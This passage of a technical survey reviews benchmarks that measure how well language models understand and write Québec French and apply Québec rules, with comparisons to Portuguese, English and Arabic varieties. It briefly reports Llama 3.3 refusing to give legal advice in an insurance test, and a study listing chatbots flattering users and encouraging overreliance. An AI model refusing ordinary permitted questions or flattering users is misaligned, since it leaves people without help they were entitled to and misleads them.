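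It is unclear whether Québec's grammar gives models more trouble than France's. Beauchemin and colleagues compared models' scores on Québec French sentence pairs with their scores on MultiBLiMP-Fr, a control set of 255 French sentence pairs. In an early version of the study, nearly all models did better on the Québec pairs. In the version published in March 2026, most models did significantly worse on them, and the most capable models showed no significant gap. The published result should take precedence, but the comparison is weak either way because the control covers only six points of grammar. A model could score differently on the two sets just because one tests harder rules.

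QFrCoLA, by Beauchemin and Khoury, tests whether a model can judge sentences, one at a time, as acceptable or unacceptable. It contains 25,153 sentences from the OQLF's site and 2,675 from the Académie française, the body that issues official guidance on French in France. A program that approved every Québec sentence would score about 69.5%, because that share of them is acceptable. Without training on the task, the large language models in the study scored lower.

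Nearly 4,000 of the sentences in QFrCoLA deal with anglicisms. One pair contrasts "répondre aux besoins" ("to meet the needs") with "rencontrer les besoins", a word-for-word copy of the English that the Office québécois de la langue française rejects. A model that accepts the second phrase loses a point, even though it would understand what the phrase means. QFrCoLA therefore measures agreement with the official norm much more than comprehension.

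### The Québec tests inside COLE

*COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) combines these four tests with 19 other French tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and runs 95 models on all of them. All tasks count equally towards the overall score, so the Québec tests make up about 17% of it. GPT-5-mini came first with 70.1, ahead of Claude Opus 4 with 67.1. On QFrCoRE, however, Claude Opus 4 got 93.5% and GPT-5-mini only 77.4%. A Québec company that chose between them by overall score would get the model that did worse on Québec expressions.

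The suite's results are also easy to overgeneralize. *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 summary of its negative findings, refers to "catastrophic failure" in understanding regional French. Many small open models do fail, but Claude Opus 4 clearly doesn't.

### Scores below chance

The idiom study concludes that over 40% of models did worse than random guessing on Québec idioms because their training on the French of France "actively misleads them", an effect it calls *negative transfer*. This could happen on a particular question. For example, a model that knows *broche* only as a brooch might choose a wrong definition about jewellery, whereas a random guess would have a one-in-ten chance of being right.

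The scores don't show it happening on a large scale. On QFrCoRE, 28 of the 111 models, or 25%, are below the random baseline, and 20 of those are within 1.3 points of it. A model can land there by giving the same number every time, which yields between 9.0% and 10.7% depending on the number. (The study's own group of weak models is larger, at 40, because it includes any that fell below the baseline on either Québec test.)

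That leaves eight models clearly below chance, and seven of them are also far below chance on the expressions from France. Gemma-2-9b, for example, got 2.2% on the Québec expressions (QFrCoRE) and 0.4% on those from France (MFrCoE). Knowledge of the French of France can't explain these seven models' low scores on expressions from France. Negative transfer remains possible for the eighth model, GPT-oss-20b, which got 6.7% on the Québec expressions and 53.1% on those from France.

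A model that scores 0.4% when guessing gives 10% must be missing the right number systematically. This could happen if it returned no usable number, or if it identified most of the right answers but counted from one instead of zero. Counting from one would explain why six of the eight models did even worse on the French expressions, which are presumably easier for them. Only the models' actual replies could show which explanation is right, so a developer who runs the test should save them and report how many were unusable.

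Aya Expanse 8B seems to appear twice in the results under slightly different names. One entry scores 9.4% on QFrCoRE and 0% on MFrCoE, while the other scores 34.1% and 67.3%. If they are the same model, the whole difference comes from how the team ran it.

### How the answer format changes the score

The small French–English model CroissantLLM has two very different scores on QFrCoRE, both from before any extra training on Québec text. Khan and colleagues report 2.9, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* reports 27.5. The studies may have used different versions of the model, since Khan and colleagues specify the chat version and the later study gives only the name CroissantLLM. But Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same name in both studies, shows a similar gap, scoring 5.8 in the first and 35.9 in the second.

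CroissantLLM's 2.9 is so low partly because it is a *macro-F1* score, the average of the model's grades on each of the ten answer positions, rather than a percentage of correct answers. Each grade combines how often the model is right when it picks that position with how often it picks that position when it should. A model that always answers "4" gets about 10% of the questions right, but its grade is about 18 for that position and zero for the other nine, so its macro-F1 is 1.8. A score of 2.9 is what one would expect from a model that gives the same answer nearly every time.

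Several other scores in that study are almost exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.83 on QFrCoRE, which matches always choosing a position that holds 10.1% of the right answers. Both Llama models scored 32.44 on QFrBLiMP, which matches always giving the answer coded 0. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.04 on QFrCoLA, which matches approving every sentence. If the models did answer this way, these scores don't measure their knowledge of Québec French.

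*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* avoids the problem by calculating which of the ten candidate answers the model assigns the highest probability, after adjusting for length, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The next table shows these scores beside those from the idiom study, where models had to reply with a number.

| Model | Replying with a number (accuracy) | Likelihood (macro-F1) |
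|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.4 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.8 | 39.1 |

The two columns use different measures, but they should give similar scores for a model that spreads its answers over all ten positions. The small models gain over 20 points when they don't have to write a number, while the 14-billion-parameter model gains only 4, presumably because it could already follow the instruction. So the answer format seems to account for much of the apparent ignorance of small models. CroissantLLM shows the same pattern on grammar, scoring 32.8 on QFrBLiMP when it had to reply and 89.2 when scored by likelihood, though the same doubt about the version applies.

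Likelihood scoring, however, may overstate what a model knows. It presumably compares the texts of the definitions, since single digits would need no adjustment for length. People wrote the true definitions for dictionaries and a machine wrote the false ones, so a model might give the true one a higher probability because of its style. The smallest Qwen model scores 30.2 and one 28 times its size scores only 39.1, which suggests that much of every score comes from something other than knowledge of Québec. A developer can check for this by deleting the expression from each question and rerunning the test. Any model that still scores well above 10% is getting answers from the definitions alone.

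### What a high score shows

Machine-written definitions could inflate scores in the ordinary format too. Beauchemin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models are especially good at recognizing text written by models in their own family. If so, the advantage is modest, since GPT-4o-mini, which wrote most of the wrong definitions, scored 73.9% on QFrCoRE and Anthropic's Claude models took the top places. The same model wrote the wrong definitions for both the Québec and France sets, so this flaw should distort the gap between the two scores less than it distorts either score.

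Contamination is harder to rule out. Some of the expressions come from public web pages, including McGill University's glossary and Québec City's tourist site, which are probably in the training data of large models. The grammar tests are just as exposed, because the OQLF publishes their answers on its website, even though COLE's organisers say on their own site that they hide the test answers to discourage cheating.

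Having seen the answers beforehand is less of a problem in a test of idioms than in a mathematics test, because everyone learns what "attache ta tuque" means by encountering it somewhere. The main risk is that a model can match the expression to a memorised glossary definition but misses its meaning in a message about layoffs.

The choice of expressions is another problem. The dictionaries include proverbs and old sayings, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* suggests that the test favours traditional vocabulary, since out-of-copyright Québec literature was the only kind of training text whose removal clearly lowered the scores. A 25-year-old from Montréal might not know all of these expressions either. The French set, by contrast, draws on a collection of public favourites. Some of the measured gap could therefore reflect how well known the idioms are rather than which region they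 come from.

Beauchemin and colleagues plan to give both tests of Québec expressions to people. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 80% does worse than its users would. They cite two English idiom tests on which people outscored GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. People got 92% on one and 100% on the other, while GPT-3 got 60% and 89%.

The prompt also tells the model that the expression comes from Québec, a hint that real users don't give. (*QFrBLiMa* separately tests whether a model can recognise Québec French without being told.) But the model sees the expression without a surrounding sentence, and context often makes an idiom easier to understand.

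The newest models in the results date from late 2025, and the best of them score close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.1 got 95.4% on QFrCoRE and 99.4% on QFrCoRT, which leaves later models little room to show improvement. However, a new release can score lower than the model it replaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.7% on Québec expressions and its successor, the Gemini 3 Pro preview, got 80.7%, even though its score on French expressions rose slightly to 99.1%. The answer format probably didn't cause the drop, since it was the same for both sets. A developer who relies on a proprietary model should therefore repeat the test with every new release.

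For models at this level, a harder and more realistic test would leave out the definitions and the word "Québec". It could show the model the woman's message about the layoffs, which ends with the expression about the hat and the wire, and ask what she expects to happen in the morning. Quebecers could then judge whether the model understood her.

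## Testing whether a model can tell the variety apart and write it

Suppose the woman in Montréal asks a chatbot to write an ad to sell a jigsaw puzzle. People in Québec usually call it a *casse-tête*, and people in France call it a *puzzle*. A model can interpret both words correctly and still use the wrong one. *Recognition* means identifying which word belongs to which region, and *production* means using the Québec word when writing for someone in Québec. A model could have either ability without the other. It might label *casse-tête* correctly but write *puzzle* by default, or it might write *casse-tête* because the conversation is full of Québec words, without being able to identify the word's region. Idiom tests measure neither ability, since they only test whether a model can interpret an expression.

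### Recognising Québec words

*QFrBLiMa*, which Nasma Chaoui and Richard Khoury of Université Laval released in November 2026, tests recognition. It contains 241 pairs of terms with the same meaning, such as *puzzle* and *casse-tête*, or *vacances universitaires* and *relâche* for a break from classes. The pairs come from the *Grand dictionnaire terminologique*, the OQLF's term bank of 53,899 records. A script collected the records that give one term for Québec or Canada and another for France or Europe. Chaoui and Khoury then wrote five sentences for each pair, making 1,205 sentence pairs that differ only in the term and the grammar around it.

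The model receives the two sentences labeled A and B, along with a question about which has more characteristics of Québec French. It can select a strong or slight preference for either one, or rate them equivalent. The scoring ignores the strength of the preference and counts "equivalent" as wrong. Each model then receives the same pair with the sentences swapped.

Swapping them matters because some models favour one position whatever it contains. The main score is therefore *order-robust accuracy*:

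order-robust accuracy = sentence pairs answered correctly in both orders / all sentence pairs

A model that always answers A gets 602 of the 1,205 pairs right, because the Québec sentence is A in those pairs. After the swap, it gets the other 603 right. It scores about 50% each time, but its order-robust accuracy is 0% because it never gets the same pair right in both orders. A model that guesses at random each time would get about 25%, because it has to guess correctly twice per pair.

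Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.53%, Claude Opus 4.8 about 76% and GPT-5.4 about 67%. Not all of these were the newest models available, since Chaoui and Khoury used GPT-6.2 to proofread the paper. Among the small open models, Gemma 4 12B got roughly half the pairs right. Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B scored between 6.56% and 11.78%, worse than a coin flip, because they answered A in 82% to 92% of their judgments. Llama 3.1 8B's score works out to about 10%, but it rarely chose A. It called the sentences equivalent 37% of the time, and when it chose one, it was wrong nearly as often as right.

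Showing each pair only once would also have overstated the better models' accuracy. Claude got 87% in one order and 82% in the other, but its score for getting both orders right was several points lower than either. Its mistakes were concentrated in particular words. It got all five sentences right for 164 of the 241 term pairs and none right for 48, so a developer could use its results to list the words it gets wrong.

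### Spotting the difference without knowing the region

The prompt also required each model to copy out the words that supported its choice, one excerpt from each sentence. A program then checked whether these excerpts were the two terms from the term bank.

| Model | Found both terms (%) | Chose the right sentence after finding both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.77 | 95.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.54 | 87.63 |
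| GPT-5.4 | 78.30 | 79.49 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 78.38 | 54.16 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 76.80 | 50.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.26 | 49.07 |

Qwen3 found the terms that differed slightly more often than Gemini, but then chose the right sentence only about half the time. Finding the terms takes no knowledge of Québec French, since the sentences are otherwise almost identical. A developer who sees a small model discuss *puzzle* and *casse-tête* in its explanation could easily overestimate its knowledge of Québec French.

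Sometimes a model matched both words to the right regions and still gave the wrong letter. In one case, Mistral NeMo correctly labelled *casse-tête*, in sentence B, as the Québec term and then answered A. This kind of error occurred in 94 of Mistral's 2,410 judgments and in 122 of Aya's, too few to explain their low scores. When scored on its excerpts instead of its letters, Mistral still assigned the terms to the right regions in only about 58% of the cases where it had found them.

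### Why classifiers do well on sources and badly on sentences

Chaoui and Khoury also trained five *classifiers*, smaller models that output a score for each label instead of writing text. The training set had 751,288 passages, half from Québec and half from France, in matching genres such as news, parliamentary debates and web forums. They labeled each passage by its source's region, so everything from Radio-Canada counted as Québec French.

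All five classifiers scored above 95% on new passages from the same sources, but between 54% and 59% on the single sentences of *QFrBLiMa*, where guessing gives 50%.

The likely reason is that a classifier can sort sources without learning regional vocabulary. An article that mentions Trois-Rivières and prices in dollars is probably from Québec, whichever variety of French it uses. Every outlet also has its own stock phrases and formatting. A nine-word sentence about finishing a jigsaw last night has none of these clues, and both versions have the same topic, so only the regional word can distinguish them.

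The classifiers had learned some vocabulary, though. When they ranked the two sentences in each pair by score, the best classifier, CamemBERT, put the Québec sentence higher in 72.45% of pairs. Suppose it gives the *puzzle* sentence 0.61 and the *casse-tête* sentence 0.66, where anything above 0.5 counts as Québec French. It ranks the pair correctly but mislabels the *puzzle* sentence as Québec French. CamemBERT's actual scores were less than 0.05 apart in about half the pairs.

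Claude's 76% is a much stronger result than CamemBERT's 72.45%, because random ranking would score 50% on CamemBERT's test, while random answers would score only 25% on Claude's, which requires a correct answer in both orders. A high score at sorting sources doesn't show that a classifier can measure how much Québec French a model writes. Developers who want to use one for this need to test it on pairs with the same topic.

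### The limits of a term bank

The item that language models failed most often pairs *airelle ponctuée* with *pomme de terre*. *Pomme de terre* normally means "potato", but the term bank also records it as a Québec name for a wild berry. The eight models failed the item in both orders in 23 of 40 attempts. Treating *pomme de terre* as ordinary French everywhere is reasonable, and many people in Montréal would probably do the same. Another hard item uses *chercheur*, normally "researcher", for someone with a role in a fire evacuation. Nobody independently checked whether the sentences make these rare meanings clear, and Chaoui and Khoury give no scores from Québec speakers for comparison.

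The term bank records official and technical terminology, so a specialized term, such as the name of an owl species, counts as much as an everyday one, such as the word for a jigsaw puzzle. The 241 pairs come from only 157 records, so related entries count several times. Claude scored 27.5% on road safety largely because it missed five pairs about *atténuateurs*, the cushions that absorb a car's impact. A Québec label also doesn't mean that Quebecers never use the other word.

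Gemini's score of 93.53% suggests that most items are answerable, but the term bank is public and Gemini may have learned from it directly. A better test of everyday usage would choose words by how often Quebecers write them and drop any item that most Quebecers get wrong.

### Drift when the model writes

A recognition test gives the model a word from each variety to choose between. When writing, the model has to come up with the word itself, and in several languages models tend to use the one from the variety with more text.

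Portuguese is probably the closest parallel to French, because Portugal and Brazil both have established written standards and Brazil supplies far more of the text online. For *P3B3*, Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) wrote 74 conversations containing 203 user messages. The messages don't reveal which variety the user speaks, but they concern subjects where the two varieties differ. In one, a user whose car is at the garage asks how else to get around. A reply will probably mention the bus, which is *autocarro* in Portugal and *ônibus* in Brazil. Gemini 3 Flash rated each reply, and the team converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

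| Model | No instruction | Told to use Brazilian Portuguese | Told to use European Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.5 | 9.6 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA-9B (built for Portugal) | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Most models leaned toward Brazilian Portuguese by default. When instructed to use European Portuguese, the strongest models did so almost entirely, but Qwen3-8B still wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese. The next generation, Qwen3.5-9B, did far better. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), which tested an earlier set of models on the same conversations, found that only AMALIA, EuroLLM and Gemma could keep to European Portuguese when instructed to.

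Light retraining does not always help. Gervásio-8B, a Llama model tuned for European Portuguese, scores 12.7 without an instruction and 46.6 with one, practically the same as the ordinary Llama model of that size (12.6 and 47.7).

The instruction to write in European Portuguese appeared only in the user's first message. Models that followed it well at the start mostly kept to it, while weaker ones drifted back towards Brazilian Portuguese over the next turns. Language experts who read a sample found that weaker models often mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A program that only counted European words like *autocarro* ("bus") would rate those replies too highly.

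The judge agreed with two experts more closely than they agreed with each other. On 200 replies rated by the experts, its agreement with them was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.69 between the experts and 0.57 for the better of two classifiers. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also gave its own replies 99.8, which could reflect bias, but a different Google model gave them 98.7. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Gemma-4-31B's 49.2 could mean that it mixes the varieties in every reply, switches between them from one reply to the next, or often avoids words that differ between the varieties.

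### American English as the default

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models for answers of about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English". Their scoring method splits an answer into runs of two to five words and looks up how frequent each run is in American and British books. If those frequencies are f_US and f_UK, a run that is more common in American books adds this much to the American total:

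evidence = log₂(f_US / f_UK) × (f_US − f_UK) / (f_US + f_UK)

A run three times as common in American books as in British ones adds 1.58 × 0.5 = 0.79 to the American total. Runs more common in British books add to a British total in the same way, and runs that contain a listed regional word count for more. The answer counts as American if the American total is larger.

On encyclopedic questions, GPT-4o's answers counted as American 79% of the time by default and 45% of the time when the prompt asked for British English. On more conversational questions, the figures were 77% and 35%. For StableLM-2, a small model from a British company, the instruction lowered the figure on encyclopedic questions only from 74% to 70%.

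The 45% probably overstates how often GPT-4o ignored the request. The method labels every answer either American or British, but fifty words on photosynthesis may contain nothing distinctively British. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the method by having it separate HuffPost articles from BBC ones, which it did with 93% accuracy. This again tests sorting by source, although the method does discard runs that contain names. Testing it on British writers' answers to the same questions would show how often it labels genuine British English "American". The larger models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also a few generations old.

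British English and European Portuguese are the older standards of their languages, and both have prestige. Models still drift away from them, so the amount of text seems to matter more than prestige. Nayeem and Rafiei found that American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matched spellings in six large collections of training text. France has both more text and more prestige than Québec, so there is little to move a model's French toward Québec's.

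### Good meaning in the wrong variety

Arabic shows the drift most clearly. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of formal writing and news, but people grow up speaking dialects that differ from it and from each other. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries with a score that multiplies two probabilities:

score = P(the text is in dialect) × P(the text belongs to the requested country)

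A reply meant to be in Egyptian Arabic scores 45% if a classifier gives it a 90% probability of being dialectal and a 50% probability of being Egyptian, because the two probabilities are multiplied. A reply in standard Arabic scores close to zero, whatever its probability of being Egyptian. When asked in English for a particular dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and it did so for only half of the dialects. The replies that failed were nearly always in standard Arabic rather than the wrong dialect.

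The models could write dialect, and human raters found no loss of fluency when they did. However, the models translated dialect into English better than English into dialect, and one of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic. Putting five sample exchanges in the prompt raised all the scores of Command-R+, one of the weaker models. These models date from 2024, but the measure was still used to score entrants in a competition for systems that write dialectal Arabic, according to *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026).

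A model can also translate a sentence accurately but write it in the wrong variety. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, had people rate 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic separately for accuracy and for dialect. EuroLLM-9B got 93.0 for accuracy and 36.4 for dialect, while Jais-2-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, got 94.6 and 98.5. EuroLLM's average of 64.7 would suggest mediocre translations rather than good ones into the wrong kind of Arabic. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, did not help identify the problem because it gave standard Arabic higher scores than dialect.

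Naming the dialect in the prompt made a large difference for some countries. GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6.0 to 23.6 for translations into Egyptian, but only from 2.6 to 7.6 for Tunisian. For Omani, the score fell from 21.0 to 18.6, perhaps because the human translations were close to standard Arabic. Jon and colleagues warn that some models may have seen the test sentences in training.

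Human ratings can blur the same distinction. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), native speakers gave the model AceGPT 90% for doing what the prompt asked, 29% for Saudi dialect and 32% for "fluency / naturalness". It seems more likely that the raters found correct standard Arabic unnatural where they expected Saudi dialect than that AceGPT writes poor Arabic. Automatic labels can fail more completely. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a language identifier scored 0% on replies to Gulf Arabic prompts, even when the replies were clearly colloquial and plausible for the region, because its labels did not match the countries in the test.

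### What a test of written Québec French would need

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the Québec French that models write. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the most detailed study of training models on Québec text, covers only understanding and leaves generated text to future work. Gemini's high score on *QFrBLiMa* therefore doesn't show that the model would put *casse-tête* in the woman's ad.

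The Portuguese conversations are worth copying. A Québec version could ask what to do with two children on Saturday and Sunday if it rains. The question is worded the same way in Québec and France, but the answer will probably mention the weekend (*fin de semaine* or *week-end*) and perhaps a jigsaw (*casse-tête* or *puzzle*). The test would then vary what the model knows about the user.

| What the model is told | What a good result looks like |
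|---|---|
| Nothing about the user or the variety | No single right answer; the result shows the model's default |
| The user lives in Trois-Rivières | About as many Québec words as a Québec writer would use |
| "Answer in Québec French", once, followed by several more questions | The same, with no decline in later replies |
| "Answer in the French of France" | Québec words disappear |
| Write a formal letter for a Québec employer | *Courriel* and other standard Québec terms, no slang |

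A model with no information about the user hasn't made a mistake if it writes *week-end*. If it still does so after she says she lives in Québec, and she would want Québec wording in the reply, the developer has a problem to fix.

For scoring, counting choices between known pairs is safer than labelling whole replies:

Québec share = Québec terms used / (Québec terms used + French equivalents used)

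Suppose 120 of a model's 200 replies contain at least one term from the list, with 90 Québec terms and 60 terms from France in total. The Québec share is then 60%. The other 80 replies don't count towards the share, but the developer should report their number, because a model could avoid *week-end* by never mentioning the weekend. One very common pair could also dominate the total, so calculating the share for each pair and then averaging the shares is better.

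The developer should have Québec writers answer the same questions and use their average share of Québec forms as the target, rather than 100%, since Quebecers sometimes write *week-end* too. If the writers average 80%, a model at 60% is leaning towards the French of France, and one at 98% may be exaggerating Québec usage.

Counting words misses grammar and doesn't measure a reply's quality. Quebecers should also rate a sample of replies without knowing who or what wrote each one, giving separate scores for correct content, natural wording, fit with Québec usage and formality. *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses similar scales for Arabic, rating dialect authenticity, coherence, fluency and formality separately. With a couple of hundred human ratings, a developer could check whether an automatic judge agrees with Quebecers about as well as they agree with one another and,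 if it does, use it to rate the remaining replies. The sample should include some replies that combine Québec vocabulary with phrasing from France, which a word count would pass but a reader in Montréal might reject.

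## Testing which facts, institutions and values a model assumes

Suppose the woman in Montréal finds a new apartment and asks a chatbot, in French, how large a deposit the landlord can demand. In France, the limit for an unfurnished apartment is one month's rent. In Ontario, a landlord can collect up to a month's rent in advance and must put it towards the last month. In Québec, a landlord can't demand a deposit at all. If the chatbot gives her the rule from France or Ontario, she may pay a month's rent that the landlord had no right to demand, even if the answer is in perfect Québec French.

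A model's *cultural default* is the set of facts, institutions, customs or values it assumes when the user hasn't said which community is meant. The wrong answer about the deposit could come from a bad default, if the model has learned Québec's rule but applied France's because the question was in French, or the model may never have learned Québec's rule. A developer can tell which by asking every question twice, once as the woman would ask it and once with "in Québec" added. If a model gets 30% right without the location and 90% with it, most of its errors come from the default. The model then needs information about where its users live, and more training on Québec law would do little. If it gets 30% both times, it lacks the knowledge. Most of the tests described below name or imply the place, so they measure knowledge.

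### Which country's rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's institutions models assume by default. They wrote 60 short prompts that didn't point to any country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them to four American and three Chinese models in both English and Mandarin. An annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded which country's rules each one used. A response that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States.

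When instructed to give a single answer, the models used American rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Mandarin ones. All seven models showed this pattern, so it doesn't depend on where the developer is based. Without that instruction, the models often answered English prompts in general terms or compared several countries, which is safer for the user. The 74.5% figure therefore applies to forced choices, and ordinary chatbots probably mislead people less often than that.

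The study did not test questions in French. If French works like the other two languages, a chatbot would answer the woman's question with the rules of France. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask where the user is or say which place its answer covers. Its answer about the deposit could begin with "If you rent in France", so she would know to ask again.

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) also found this problem in a test of three models that drew on 3,077 English-language requests for information from real conversations with chatbots. The four most common failures were taking an American perspective, flattering the user, encouraging too much reliance on the model and handling vulnerable people badly. Giving the models web search did not consistently improve their answers. Searching for deposit rules is of little use until the chatbot knows where the user lives.

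Tests with one correct answer per question can't detect when a model assumes the wrong local context. *XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) therefore collected 3,000 questions in eight languages and allowed the answer to vary by place. For example, "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" refers to the World Trade Center for an English speaker, but a Korean may mean the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, matched the expected answer on 43% of the questions that have the same answer everywhere and 20% of those whose answer varies by place.

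Part of that drop is unrelated to place. Gemma's score also fell in English, from 59% to 38%, even though the expected answers there are the original ones, so the questions whose answers vary must be harder in general. *XLQA* also assigns one place to each language. A French edition built the same way would have to be based on either Paris or Montréal, probably Paris.

### Canadian rules, asked in English and in French

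Canada is a good place to test whether the language of a question changes the quality of the answer, because the same regulations apply to English and French speakers. For *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML*, a study presented at the TALN conference in 2026, Knowles, Azadi and colleagues wrote 104 English questions about safety and regulation and translated them into French by hand. Each question names the province or territory. One asks when children in Ontario should receive a combined vaccine, and a complete answer lists 2, 4, 6 and 18 months.

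Annotators checked the answers of three small models against official sources. They recorded whether each answer was complete and whether it contained an error. A majority vote decided each label.

| 312 answers in each language | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with no errors | 62 (20%) | 39 (13%) |
| Incomplete, with at least one error | 137 (44%) | 175 (56%) |

The models did poorly in English and worse in French. Naming the province didn't always stop them from applying foreign rules. Ontario gives the hepatitis B vaccine in grade 7, but some answers recommended it at birth, as American guidance did at the time.

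Knowles and colleagues then used Microsoft Word to translate each French question into English, had the model answer in English, and used Word to translate the answer into Canadian French. This narrowed the gap. For the Granite model, the best of the three in French, it produced six more complete and error-free answers but also nine more answers with errors.

Translating a question into English can only help if the model has the relevant knowledge in English. That is likely for Canadian vaccine schedules, which governments publish in both languages, and less likely for topics that Quebecers discuss mainly in French. The translation also has to preserve the question's meaning, which is lost if the idiom "attache ta tuque avec de la broche" becomes advice about hats.

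The study is a limited guide to Québec. Only ten of its questions concern the province, all about winter tires, while more than half concern vaccines in Ontario. The models had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and Knowles and colleagues report that large commercial models gave much better answers in later trials, though the gap between the languages seemed to remain. The study compares English with French, so it can't show whether the French answers were wrong because they followed the rules of France.

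### Québec insurance

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) tested Québec rules in much more depth. Private law in Québec is based on a civil code, whereas the other provinces, like England and most of the United States, follow the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Most legal benchmarks and specialised legal models come from common-law countries. Beauchemin and Khoury built their benchmark from 807 four-option multiple-choice questions, which they scanned from 25 handbooks that prepare people for Québec's insurance licensing exams. The handbooks exist only on paper, so the models had probably never seen the questions.

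OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 51 models, at 76.1%. French-Alpaca, one of the models specialised in French, scored 31.9%, compared with 28.9% for always choosing C. The results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably score higher.

However, these scores don't show what a model assumes, because the prompt specifies that it is an insurance agent in Québec. They may not show much about Québec law either. In the published example, a golf ball hits a man on the head, and the model must pick the defence that would be *irrelevant* if he sued the club. The correct answer is the Good Samaritan rule, which protects people who help in an emergency. The other options are warning signs along the course, his acceptance of the game's risks and shared responsibility. Anyone who knows a little law from anywhere could answer that. Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that reasoning matters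 more in this test than memorised law, since the models that reason at length before answering scored highest.

A sharper test would use only questions whose answers differ between Québec, France and Ontario, and offer all three answers as options. For the rental deposit, the options would be no deposit (Québec), a month's rent as security (France) and a month's rent towards the last month (Ontario). Each mistake would show which place the model had assumed.

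#### Supplying the rules with the question

A developer can also use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Beauchemin and Khoury used a 2.6-million-token collection of Québec laws, standard contracts and official guidance on car insurance.

| Model | Without documents (%) | With documents (%) |
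|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.9 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek's score nearly doubled, which suggests that a model without much knowledge of Québec can apply the province's rules once it has them. The scores of Gemini and Llama collapsed, and the failures that Beauchemin and Khoury report are mostly about format, although they describe the documents as a distraction that makes some capable models unsafe. Gemini often wrote a long explanation when the test required a single letter, and Llama often refused to give legal advice. A customer might prefer Gemini's explanation to a letter, but Llama's refusal would be useless to her. Both count as wrong answers, so an insurer choosing a model should read the replies as well as the scores.

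Supplying documents doesn't prevent every error in written answers. *Quebec Automobile Insurance Question-Answering With Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Beauchemin, Khoury and Gagnon, 2024), an earlier test on Québec car insurance, found that 5% to 13% of answers included a false statement that could mislead a customer.

### Knowledge that only the community has written down

Some facts about a community appear mainly in its own language. Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, compared Cantonese and Bavarian Wikipedia articles with the Mandarin and German articles on the same subjects. They wrote 472 questions about facts that were in the introduction of the Cantonese or Bavarian article but missing from the introduction of its Mandarin or German counterpart. They then asked six open models those questions in Mandarin or German.

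One question is about the name of a folk dance, the Hiatamadl. According to the Bavarian article, it comes from the song "Koa Hiatamadl mog i net" ("I don't like shepherd girls"). Qwen2.5-72B answered that the name meant "here we dance" in a dialect from around Vienna. Given the introduction of the German article, it answered "hill girl". It answered correctly once it was given the Bavarian text.

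| Share of correct answers across the six models | Cantonese facts (%) | Bavarian facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8–20 | 12–24 |
| With the standard introduction | 10–33 | 12–27 |
| With the local introduction | 69–89 | 60–81 |

The low scores in the top row are hard to interpret. The annotators chose facts that the standard introduction lacks, so many of the facts are obscure. There is no comparison set of equally obscure facts from the Mandarin and German articles. Fewer than 40% of the articles were about the region where people speak the local variety. Others covered topics such as Japanese footballers or the Doppler effect, and the models did no worse on regional subjects than on the rest.

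The bottom row is more useful. Even models presumably trained on little Cantonese or Bavarian could find answers in texts in those languages. Translating the Cantonese texts into Mandarin first barely changed how many answers were correct. Québec has no Wikipedia of its own, but its government, courts and newspapers publish a great deal in French, which a developer could retrieve for any model that reads French.

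### Basque trivia

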